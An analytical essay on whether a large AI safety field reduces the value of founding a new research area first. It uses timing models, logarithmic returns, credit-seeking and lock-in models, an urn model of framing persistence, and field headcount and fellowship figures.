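# Does a Large AI Safety Field Shrink the Reward for Starting a New Area First?

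## What early movers do, and why their reward may be shrinking

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Much of the work is on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Other people in the field work on misuse, security, law and international agreements, or the danger that a few people could use very capable systems to seize power.

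AI safety researchers work at companies that build AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at universities, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models from outside the companies. Governments have also set up their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Where people work may affect what they can study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger describes a common feeling that working on the most advanced models requires joining a company, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

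80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, puts the field at a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. A common way to enter is through a fellowship, a funded programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor for weeks or months. MATS and SPAR take aspiring researchers, while Horizon and IAPS run similar programmes for people going into policy. Grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, fund projects like these. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. That figure is probably too high, because a funder ran the survey and the respondents were people who had stayed in the field. It still suggests that the people who run these programmes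 can steer many newcomers.

A problem area, or subfield, of AI safety is a set of related questions that some people work on as their main job. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls meeting Chris Olah at a conference in 2015, when Olah worked on AI at Google, and credits him with more or less founding this area and coining its name. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and researchers at rival companies also took up the subject. A commenter on Matthews's post did a rough search of citations to the past year's interpretability papers and put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with other companies far behind.

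A first mover is a person or group that names a problem area and starts work on it before others do, as Olah did here. A fast follower enters soon after the area is named. Followers start with an existing framing, meaning the area's name, central question, picture of the threat and preferred measure.

The early-mover premium is the extra good a researcher does in the world by founding an area, compared with joining it later or leaving it for others to found. This is different from credit, which researchers also care about. Transformer notes that machine-learning researchers post on preprint servers partly to lower the odds of getting scooped. But if a rival publishes the same finding a month earlier, the scooped researcher loses credit and everyone else still gets the finding. The size of the premium therefore depends on what would have happened without the founder.

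### When an hour of work counts most

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of work depends on when it is done. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and Ord expected efforts to reduce them to last decades. He found one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people struggle to see how likely distant threats are, what form they will take, and how to act on them. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that AI was not the most critical risk, that she had picked the wrong part of it, or that policy mattered more. He adds that her effort would also have been wasted if mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway.

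Unlike the other possibilities, this last one doesn't involve a mistake about the threat. A founder can choose the right problem, understand it, do good work on it, and still add little because somebody else was about to start.

But Ord also describes three kinds of work that are worth more when done early. The first is course-setting, which changes the direction of later work instead of adding to it, so everything afterwards benefits. The second is self-improvement. A degree is useful for more years if someone takes it at the start of a career, and an organisation that becomes more efficient early benefits for longer. The third is growth, which covers anything that turns an hour now into several hours later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting does far better, at least until the most easily reached people have all joined, and Ord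 thinks an early hour of it could very well produce a hundred hours of later work.

The remaining effect Ord describes is serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish the fourth storey of a tower before starting the fifth. If safety research has many such stages, adding many researchers later cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the gain from starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

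He roughly estimated, from judgement rather than data, that specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respectability for a subject, or gives a young movement something concrete to raise money on. Such research is valuable because it affects direction or growth.

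Founding a problem area mixes all of these kinds of work. The founder's own first experiments are specific research, which Ord values less. Choosing the question is course-setting and drawing in other people is growth, both of which he values more. So his view of founders depends on how much of their work is specific research and how much is course-setting or growth. People who disagree about the early-mover premium are roughly disagreeing about this split.

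Ord's assumption about AI timelines is now dated. He relied on surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took quite seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. If timelines are that short, threats are closer and easier to see, and growth has less time to compound. A head start of one or two years would be a much larger share of the remaining time than it was under Ord's assumption.

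### The argument that followers shrink the premium

Nobody seems to have written a definitive version of this argument. Parts of it appear in careers guides and forum threads, mostly in discussions of other topics. Together, the parts make the following argument.

1. The field is now large.
2. People and money move quickly into a problem once it has a name.
3. So a founder brings an area forward by only a short time.
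4. So the early-mover premium is small.

The evidence for the field's size comes from 80,000 Hours, but the relevant pool may be larger than the people who call themselves AI safety researchers. According to one reader's summary, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the safety work that comes out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) is small compared with even a single academic subfield. It also argues that ordinary AI research overlaps with short-term safety work, which overlaps with long-term safety work, and that academia may eventually contribute far more than everyone else. The reader accepts most of this but doubts that it matters much, since one could say something similar about almost any field.

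The careers guide's staff have seen several organisations go from a pilot to reaching hundreds of people within a year or two, but those are training and recruiting projects, and a course can add students much faster than a research area can add good researchers. Ideas do seem to spread faster than they did. A commenter on Matthews's post counts 17 months from Anthropic's hiring of its first researcher on AI welfare (whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally) to its chief executive's public admission that nobody knows whether the models are conscious. The same commenter reckons that AI risk took about a decade to go from speculative to mainstream. These intervals measure attention, though, and a company can change what its executives say in public without staffing an area. The guide's staff also think there are many promising ideas for expanding AI safety that no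 one has seriously tried, which is some evidence against the idea that the field fills every gap.

Henry, another commenter under Matthews's post, argues most bluntly that the founder's contribution is small. He thinks AI companies would probably have done interpretability research without any safety movement, because customers do not want a black box. He says much the same about Redwood Research's work on measuring and checking rogue behaviour, which he thinks any maker of a reliable AI product would have strong reasons to do.

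Someone who works in the field answered that some of these projects would have happened otherwise and some would not, and that even for those that would have, "happening earlier is still better". This defence of founders concedes a lot, because for such projects it rests only on head-start value, the part of the premium that comes from an area's work beginning sooner than it otherwise would. That part shrinks as followers get faster. The commenter made a stronger claim about Redwood, saying that it had pioneered AI control (ways of getting useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its operators) and that anyone who dug into the details would find this fairly counterfactual, but neither side provided those details.

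The fact that followers arrive quickly does not by itself show that the founder had only a small head start. If fifty people enter an area within a year of the paper that named it, they were ready to follow, but it doesn't follow that any of them would have written the paper soon, or at all. The argument needs a second person who would have started the area at about the same time, and the number of followers is only indirect evidence that such a person existed. Henry's point about customers is better evidence, since commercial demand gives many companies the same reason to begin. It should also apply to other problems that annoy paying users, but it applies poorly to problems that no customer will complain about.

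Quick followers can even raise the value of going first. If a well-chosen name and question can now attract fifty people, when ten years ago they would have attracted two, the founder brings more labour to the area with the same paper. In Ord's terms, this is growth. Whether that growth outweighs the shorter head start depends on how soon someone else would have attracted those fifty people to the same question.

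### The argument that the premium survives them

The reply accepts that followers come quickly.

1. Founders choose an area's framing.
2. Newcomers inherit that framing and mostly keep it.
3. So founders go on shaping the work of people who arrive long after them, however quickly those people come.
4. So much of the premium survives.

MacAskill comes closest to stating this from experience. He told 80,000 Hours that he sat in on the seminars for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, in 2012 and 2013, and found them frustrating because he thought the subject was unrealistic and would have little influence. He now thinks he was wrong. He says that early work has enormously influenced today's conversation about misaligned AI, though most people don't realise where the ideas came from, and that early work in some other areas could do the same.

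Newcomers do not know the source of the framing, so they may mistake it for the problem itself instead of something they can argue with. That makes them more likely to keep it, even if a better one is available. Here, "framing persistence" means this tendency to keep the first framing.

Henry does not accept MacAskill's example. He points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, so the public had the idea of a dangerous superintelligent machine long before the safety movement existed, and might have returned to it anyway once chatbots became good. Henry and MacAskill may be talking about different things. Films can explain why the general fear is familiar, but they explain much less well why researchers split the problem into the particular questions they did, and a framing consists of those questions.

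Even if the first framing of an area lasts forever, it adds to the premium only to the extent that other likely founders would have framed the area differently. One contributor to the forum thread *evalu's Shortform* guesses that an AI safety movement with other origins might have cared less about extinction and more about mundane risks.

The same contributor also criticizes the actual founders' legacy. In this person's view, large language models have come to associate safety with hostility between AI and humanity, and the effect has been extremely negative, though the world is still probably better off than it would have been with the alternative movement. This is one person's conjecture, but it raises a possibility that the reply's supporters tend to overlook, that a lasting framing can be a bad one. Because framings persist, a founder's choice can do more good or more harm, and a careless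 first mover could leave an area worse off than if it had waited a year for someone better.

### Areas that are still nearly empty

If any premium remains, it should be in areas where few people have started. MacAskill works on what he calls AGI preparedness, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as a human. In 2025 he described its aim as finding neglected challenges comparable in importance to an AI takeover.

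In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a list that included the concentration of power, the prevention of AI-assisted coups, AI character, and the rights and welfare of AI systems. He described AI character, the personality and dispositions that a company trains into its models, as the work of a handful of people inside a few companies. Google DeepMind reportedly had no dedicated team for it. He expects the rights and welfare of AI systems to become a mainstream concern within five years, although almost no one takes the issue seriously yet.

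That forecast about AI welfare is a useful test of the two arguments because MacAskill himself expects others to enter the area. If he is right, the case for starting now has to rest on the value of five extra years of work or on shaping how later researchers frame the area. He makes the second kind of argument for AI character. How companies design the character of today's models may set precedents for the character of a superintelligence, so early answers could have a lasting influence.

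Not everybody should rush into a new area, because it can put only so many newcomers to useful work. That number, its absorptive capacity, depends on its mentors, organisations and open questions, and is very small for an area with three researchers. Ord's essay already contains advice that would suit most people. He thought the best careers for reducing risk might shift over the decades from movement-building and course-setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Someone who spends two years becoming a good engineer or a trusted official can move into AI welfare or anti-coup policy once there is somebody to work for, and loses little if the area turns out to be a mistake.

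Waiting only works if a few people do not wait. It is also advice for joiners, and being the tenth person in an area can be worth little even if being the first is worth a lot. First movers and joiners may differ in temperament as much as in timing. Some alignment researchers told MacAskill that people who think about the big picture add much more than people who treat AI safety as a job. If so, a large supply of the second kind is a poor substitute for the first when an area has no name yet. One of MacAskill's own reasons for starting early was that the questions were messy and confusing, and training in moral philosophy helps with those. Most fellowship applicants could not give that reason.

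## What models of timing and imitation predict

The argument that followers shrink the premium and the argument that it survives them concern different quantities. Writing the premium as a sum keeps them apart:

*premium = (value per year of a staffed area × years by which the founder brings it forward) + (share of the first framing that persists × value at stake in the choice of framing)*

The first bracket is the value of the head start, and quick followers reduce the number of years in it. The second bracket is the value of framing, which includes most of Ord's course-setting. It measures how much better the area would do under the founder's framing than under the next likely founder's, so it can be zero or negative.

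Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a staffed area produces 10 units of value a year, the founder brings it forward by five years, 30% of the first framing persists, and the choice of framing is worth 100 units. The premium is then (10 × 5) + (0.3 × 100) = 80 units. The other rows of the table show what happens if someone else would have started the area only a year later.

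| Head start | Share of framing that persists | Head-start value | Framing value | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 year | 30% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 year | 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 year | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Cutting the head start by four-fifths only halves the premium, because the framing value does not change. Framing then makes up three-quarters of the remaining premium.

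With a shorter head start, a bad framing can also more easily outweigh the benefit of starting early. Suppose the founder's framing is 100 units worse than the one the next person would have chosen. With a five-year head start, the founder's net contribution is still positive, at 50 − 30 = 20. With a one-year head start, it is 10 − 30 = −20, and the area would have been better off waiting for the next person.

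A one-year delay can still matter a lot if there is a deadline. If the area's answers will be useless after three years, because companies will have built the systems in question by then, starting a year late removes a third of the area's working life. The share of work lost can be larger. If researchers would do 10, 20 and 40 person-years of work in the area's first three years, starting a year late leaves time for only the 10 and the 20, which loses 40 of the 70 person-years. The loss is smaller if followers make up for the late start by joining faster.

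A close deadline reduces the framing value too, if the framing matters only through work done before the deadline. If the 100 units were spread evenly over ten years, a three-year deadline would leave 30, and the framing would be worth 30% of that, or 9. The premium would be 19, and the head start, at 10, would again be the larger part.

The forum post *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the value of improving the long-run future also depends on how likely humanity is to avoid an AI takeover by default. It gives several reasons to expect the default future to be better if AI arrives later. So a year saved under a short deadline may be a large share of an area's work but go towards a future that is in worse shape for other reasons.

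### Why the first ten people may be worth as much as the next ninety

The sum above gives a staffed area the same value per year whether it has five people or five hundred. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed that in an area with many different problems, total benefit rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go in. Going from 1 to 10 people would then add as much value as going from 10 to 100.

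To see the reasoning behind the rule, suppose an area has ten problems that take about 1 person-year each, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100. If the easy and hard problems are equally valuable on average, researchers who start with the easiest get the same benefit from each group, but each group takes ten times as much work as the one before.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt says the logarithmic rule requires that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that benefit not depend much on difficulty, and that no single discovery be far bigger than the rest. He also checked what happens when people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one example, doubling resources cut the value of further work by a factor of about 1.4, where the logarithmic rule gives 2. With a wider spread of problems the factor was 1.9, so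 the rule did not depend much on researchers choosing well.

Some data are consistent with logarithmic returns, under which exponentially growing resources produce discoveries at a steady rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States do too, although Cotton-Barratt grants that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

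He also warns that the rule breaks down at the very start of a field, where founders work and where returns may be higher. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in young ones. Under a square-root rule, going from 10 to 100 people is worth about three times as much as going from 1 to 10. In that case, a founder who attracts many others does much more good than the logarithmic rule implies.

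Funders use the logarithmic rule too. According to the forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has written that it thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which means that doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. For GiveWell, which recommends global-health charities, Open Philanthropy used a curve on which doubling the spending lowers that value by about 23%.

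If the logarithmic rule holds, a big pool of followers is worth less than its size suggests. Measured from a baseline of one person, a hundred people in a new area produce only twice the benefit of ten. When the first ten arrive therefore matters much more per person than when the next ninety do, and a founder has the best chance of affecting when the first ten arrive.

The founder's own research looks less valuable if many others will follow. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) starts from the same rule and finds that the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work, past and future, that a problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. Suppose two areas are empty today, but one will get 20 person-years of work in time and the other 500. An extra person-year is worth 25 times as much in the first area. On this model, a founder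 gains nothing from an area being empty now if it will soon be crowded.

In this model, nobody's arrival depends on what the founder does. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption was questionable, so he built a second model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. So the same contribution matters more when less work has been done. In an area with four person-years behind it, a fifth raises the total by a quarter at every later date.

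In this second model, quicker followers do not reduce the founder's contribution if returns to work are logarithmic. Suppose a founder adds 10% to an area's total work. If the total doubles every five years, the area is about eight months ahead of where it would have been. If quicker followers make it double every year, the same 10% puts the area only seven weeks ahead. But the area then also progresses five times as fast, so each week of lead adds five times as much progress, and the two effects cancel exactly.

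Much depends on why followers come. If they would have come anyway, the founder's extra work adds little to a large total. If they come because of work already done, that work keeps its full value however quickly they arrive. Real areas presumably lie in between, as Cotton-Barratt thought his own case did. He compared work on AI that might arrive within 20 years of 2015 with work on AI that might arrive in the five or so decades after that, using rough guesses from colleagues at the institute. With the median guesses, extra work on the earlier scenario was about three times as valuable under the first model, while extra work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable under the second.

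### When people who want credit fill a gap by themselves

Neither model explains why researchers move into an area. Philosophers of science have studied one motive, the wish for credit, and their models give the best theoretical reason to think gaps fill without a founder.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray pictures, or they can guess and build toy models. They all think X-rays are more promising, so they all use X-rays, and nobody is building models if that turns out to be the method that works. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, each person using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's odds are the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists use X-rays, those odds fall,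 and some chemists do better by switching to models.

Suppose there are 60 chemists, and X-rays and the other method have a 60% and a 30% chance of success if enough people work on them. The prize-seekers settle at 40 on X-rays and 20 on the other method, where each person has a 1.5% chance of the prize. Together they have a 90% chance of finding the structure, since Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add. The high-minded chemists, who all work on X-rays, have a 60% chance.

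The same reasoning, applied to problem areas instead of methods, counts against a large early-mover premium. Crowded areas offer each person less credit, so somebody will move to the empty one even if nobody is motivated by the good of the world.

Kitcher noted that some methods make almost no progress until a critical mass of people works on them. Suppose all 60 chemists work on X-rays, so each has a 1% chance of the prize, and the second method needs ten people to reach its full 30% chance of success. Under Kitcher's equation for this case, one chemist who switches has about a 0.84% chance of the prize, so nobody switches alone, even though any two who switched together would each have about 1.6%.

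His remedy is a lab director who can bring several graduate students along. A funder that pays for a small team could do the same, as could a founder who persuades one friend to join. In this model the founder contributes by coordinating people, since having the idea first doesn't help if nobody else joins.

The size of the field also matters. If the critical mass stays at ten while the number of chemists grows to 72, each one's share of the popular method drops below 0.84%, and a single chemist now gains by leaving. A large field can therefore fill a gap that a small one leaves open, which gives the first argument a mechanism it lacked.

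Kitcher draws the opposite conclusion about size. In his equations, the critical mass grows with the community, so large communities are more likely to get stuck. The disagreement is over whether a new area needs a small, fixed number of people or a fixed share of the field. For a research question that a few people can make progress on, a small, fixed number seems more accurate. An area that needs a new institution, or agreement among several governments, may be closer to Kitcher's case.

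Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, studies the rule that gives credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first, no matter how close the others were. He explains this rule as a way of spreading effort efficiently over research programmes, and argues that it works especially well when any success after the first adds little.

That condition fits discoveries better than new areas. Once someone has proved a theorem, a second proof is worth much less, but a second research group in an area with one group may be worth nearly as much as the first. The priority rule also rewards founders with credit, which does not lose value as followers get faster. So people might keep racing to found areas even when doing so does less good than it used to, and their eagerness would be poor evidence that the premium is large.

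Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines ways the credit system could fail. When the system works, credit draws scientists to promising new ideas and away from fashionable ones that already have too many people. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that the argument assumes published findings will replicate, while the priority rule discourages scientists from checking them. This could affect how an area frames a threat. If newcomers get little credit for redoing a founder's first experiments, the area can go on using a framing based on a result nobody has repeated.

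Some researchers do not choose problems for the credit. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled communities of followers, who copy what others are doing, and mavericks, who avoid it. They found that mavericks make followers more productive, so a mixture of the two is ideal in many research domains. Kitcher gives the example of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s although geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that continents could not move. A model in which everyone seeks the best odds of a prize would not predict du Toit's choice, and it may also predict too few founders of unpopular problem areas.

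### Why a first choice can stick

In Kitcher's first model, the community ends up split 40 and 20 no matter how the first chemists divide themselves. If problem framings behaved like this, the framing value would be close to zero, because newcomers would leave crowded framings for less crowded ones until the founder's influence was gone.

But a research approach can often become more useful as more people take it up, because they share code and test sets, and reviewers learn the vocabulary. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an economic-history encyclopedia, describes a similar effect in railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more of the lines they connect to use it.

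*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. People arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice.

At first everyone takes their natural favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Sooner or later one technology gets far enough ahead for its popularity to outweigh the other group's preference, and from then on everybody chooses it. Arthur calls this lock-in. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

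Suppose a lead of six is enough to win over the other group. If A and B start level, each has an even chance of locking in, which happens after 36 adopters on average. If a founder's first three recruits all choose A, its chance rises to 75%, and lock-in takes 27 more adopters on average.

The process depends on the number of adopters, not on how quickly they arrive. If those 27 people used to take five years to arrive and now take six months, the first framing has the same chance of winning but wins much sooner, so anyone who thinks it is wrong has less time to say so.

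Arthur's adopters are rational and know everything about the options available when they choose, yet the market can still lock in to the worse technology. Lock-in is hard to undo because the gap between the technologies widens with every new adopter. In Arthur's example, a government wants to keep both road and rail healthy by subsidising whichever has fallen behind. Small subsidies will not revive the weaker one, and large ones will tip the market and drive out the other. A funder who dislikes an area's first framing faces a similar choice, and would do better to support an alternative while the area is still small.

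Lock-in is not inevitable even when a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from use run out. Lasting differences among users can also keep two methods going. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s because they had access to different cotton, and one machine worked well only with a narrow range of grades while the other could handle many. Similarly, in AI safety, government staff who need a legal standard and engineers who need a test that runs overnight might keep separate framings of the same area.

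Whether a first framing persists therefore depends on whether it becomes more or less attractive to newcomers as more people adopt it. Both could happen at once. A newcomer may choose an area where there is still credit to win, then use that area's standard test because everyone else does. Followers would then arrive quickly and first framings would still persist, so each of the original arguments would be right about its own part of the question. This is a guess about how people behave, and the models do not settle it.

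### An urn with two colours

Under Arthur's assumptions, one framing eventually takes over the whole area. In a simpler model, the two framings can share an area, and it is clearer why the first one declines.

Suppose three researchers in an area use the founder's framing and one uses another, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen person already in the area. This is equivalent to an urn with three red balls and one white, where we repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour.

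If red, which stands for the founder's framing, currently has a 75% share, the next ball has a 75% chance of being red, so on average it leaves the share unchanged. The same holds at every later step, so the expected share of red stays at 75% whether four hundred newcomers arrive or four thousand.

The final share of red balls in a single urn can differ greatly from the average. After a long run, its standard deviation is about 19 percentage points, and red has a one-in-eight chance of ending up in the minority. Most of the variation arises early, when each new ball is a large part of the total. If the urn starts with 30 red and 10 white balls, the expected share is the same, but the standard deviation is only about 7 points. A founder who wants a framing to last would therefore benefit from bringing in a few dozen people who share it before the crowd arrives.

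Pure copying is too extreme, so now let some newcomers think for themselves. Suppose a fraction *e* of them choose independently, according to their own preferred mix, and the rest copy. The gap between the current mix and the preferred mix then shrinks, on average, by a factor of about

*(old size / new size)^e*

Each newcomer moves the expected mix towards the preferred one by *e* times the gap between the two, divided by the size of the area. The formula adds up these moves.

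Suppose an area grows from 4 people to 400. At the start, 75% of its people use the founder's framing, but only 25% of newcomers would if they chose independently, a gap of 50 points. If a fifth of newcomers choose independently, the gap shrinks to about 20 points and the founder's framing ends with a share of about 45%. If only a twentieth do, the gap shrinks to about 40 points and the share ends at about 65%.

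Newcomers' independence erodes a founder's framing much more than growth does. If the share of newcomers who choose for themselves, *e*, is a fifth, an area has to become 32 times larger to halve the gap. If it is a twentieth, the area has to become about a million times larger, which no research area will. If it is half, fourfold growth is enough. A founder's influence therefore depends much more on who joins than on whether a field can send 100 people or 400. People from a nearby discipline with its own habits may have a high *e*, while students who learn the area from the founder's reading list probably have a low one.

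The formula also has no term for speed, so four hundred people have the same effect on the mix whether they arrive in one year or in ten. Speed could still matter indirectly, because newcomers who have a few weeks to choose a project may copy more than people who have spent a year reading. If so, a field with quick followers might preserve framings better than a slow one, though this is only a conjecture.

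These results can go into the framing bracket once we subtract the 25% of the work that newcomers would have put on the founder's framing without any founder. The founder then adds about 20 percentage points when *e* is a fifth and about 40 when it is a twentieth. If the choice of framing is worth 100 units, as before, the founder's contribution is worth about 20 or 40 units. With a one-year head start, the premium is about 30 or 50 units.

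The difference can also be zero. If 75% of independent newcomers would have preferred the founder's framing anyway, it keeps its 75% share permanently, but none of that share is due to the founder.

### What the models leave out

All of these models start with the options already known. Kitcher's chemists know both methods and the odds that each will succeed. He defends this as an idealisation that refines scientists' ordinary sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Arthur's adopters compare two technologies that already exist, and the urn has white balls in it from the start. Founding an area adds an option that nobody had considered, which never happens in these models.

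The models predict what people will do once they see a gap in the field, but the number of years before a second person sees it is an input. Anyone using the models to estimate the premium for being first has to guess that number, which is a serious limitation.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw argues more generally that people can't predict reasonably well what research will discover, though the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon all implicitly assume they can. Shaw would rather hand out research money by lottery. The criticism applies especially to young areas, where nobody has a track record to predict from.

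Models of spending over time leave out followers. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, for example, models a single funder who controls all the community's money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on gaining influence. This is a sensible way to study what a whole field should do, but it cannot show how much one founder adds, because the model includes nobody else who might have moved first.

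When the models do give an answer, it depends heavily on inputs that people are bad at guessing. Five researchers estimated for Cotton-Barratt how much more work the later AI problem would receive than the earlier one, and their answers ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. With his other median figures unchanged, the lowest estimate makes extra work on the earlier problem less than half as valuable as work on the later one, and the highest makes it about ten times as valuable. He says his conclusions depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change them substantially.

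The value at stake in a framing is even harder to estimate than its persistence, because that requires knowing how an area would have gone under a framing that nobody adopted. Studies of publications in other sciences can give rough estimates of persistence, but even a perfect count of who uses a framing would not show whether they copied it or chose it independently. Suppose 75% of the 400 people in an area use the founder's framing. Each newcomer might have copied a randomly chosen earlier member, starting from three people who used the framing and one who did not. Or all 400 might have chosen independently, with most of them thinking the framing is right. Telling these cases apart would require many areas with similar beginnings, but each area of AI safety has happened only once. Across many such areas, copying would produce final shares with a standard deviation of about 19 points, while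 independent choice would put nearly all of them within about four points of 75%.

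## How many people and how much money can move into a new area

A founder's head start depends partly on how many other people could take up the same problem and how much money there is to pay them. The field's fast-follow capacity is the number of suitable people and the amount of money it can move into a newly named area within a year or two. Nobody publishes figures for this capacity. We can guess at it, with wide margins, from published headcounts, fellowship figures and spending plans, and from a few researchers' early tests of how much of a newcomer's work AI systems can do.

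### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI safety and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time workers as one. He based each estimate on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. In September 2025 he put the total at about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

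Doubling in three years is growth of 26% a year, but the curve McAleese fitted to his technical data grows by only 21%. Two features of his method could explain the gap. He found more organisations the second time, so part of the increase from 300 to 600 probably comes from groups he had missed in 2022, which makes growth look too fast. He also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so his data for 2010 includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind. That makes the early counts too high and growth look too slow. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, when the data had about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

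He puts the growth of non-technical work at about 30% a year. Weighting his two rates by headcount gives 25% for the whole field, or about 275 more people a year on a base of 1,100.

The base count is probably too low. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, so the large companies make up only 15% of his technical total. A reader put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese granted that he could be missing many company staff who work on safety some of the time. An academic researcher, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many others do the same work without the label. The researcher estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese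 listed 10.

Some errors make the count too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed at 25, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. Still, one reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up between his two counts, which suggested that he was finding people he had missed before. Extending that pattern to the present, the reader guessed that the true number of technical researchers was 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's count, or 900 to 1,200. The inference is a bit shaky, because McAleese had also changed his assumption about how organisations grow, and that change alone would raise the old figures.

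Nobody seems to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation count since. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives 80,000 Hours' estimate that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, without a breakdown. Including people in complementary roles is one way to reach thousands. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the number working directly on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 400 (range 200 to 1,000), with about 800 more in complementary roles. At the same two-to-one ratio, McAleese's count of 1,100 would become 3,300. That is a little too high, because the count already includes some organisations that mainly train or house researchers.

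At the other end, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She based this on a rough estimate of how AI companies staff their safety work.

Operations staff and recruiters help organisations grow, but they will not take up a new research question. So for a technical problem, the number of people who could become fast followers is closer to McAleese's 600, or to the reader's 1,200, than to 3,300.

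### Fellowships

Newcomers matter more than the total suggests because they have not yet committed to an area. MATS, the fellowship with the most public data, had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors in its first four years. The programme lasts about three months and provides fellows with a stipend, housing and money for computing. About three-quarters continue for another six to twelve months with full funding. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

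For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applications, 100 mentors and 120 offers. About 600 applicants scored well enough to apply to particular mentors, so nearly 500 people who had passed most of the selection received no offer. A new programme, or a founder with a grant, could recruit from that group within weeks.

MATS then added its first autumn cohort, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. If all three are about the size of the summer one, MATS will train about 360 people a year, four-fifths as many as it trained in its first four years. The autumn cohort has two new tracks, one in biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Applications closed on 7 June and the programme was to begin on 28 September, sixteen weeks later. Applications for the following cohort closed on 6 September, for a start on 19 January.

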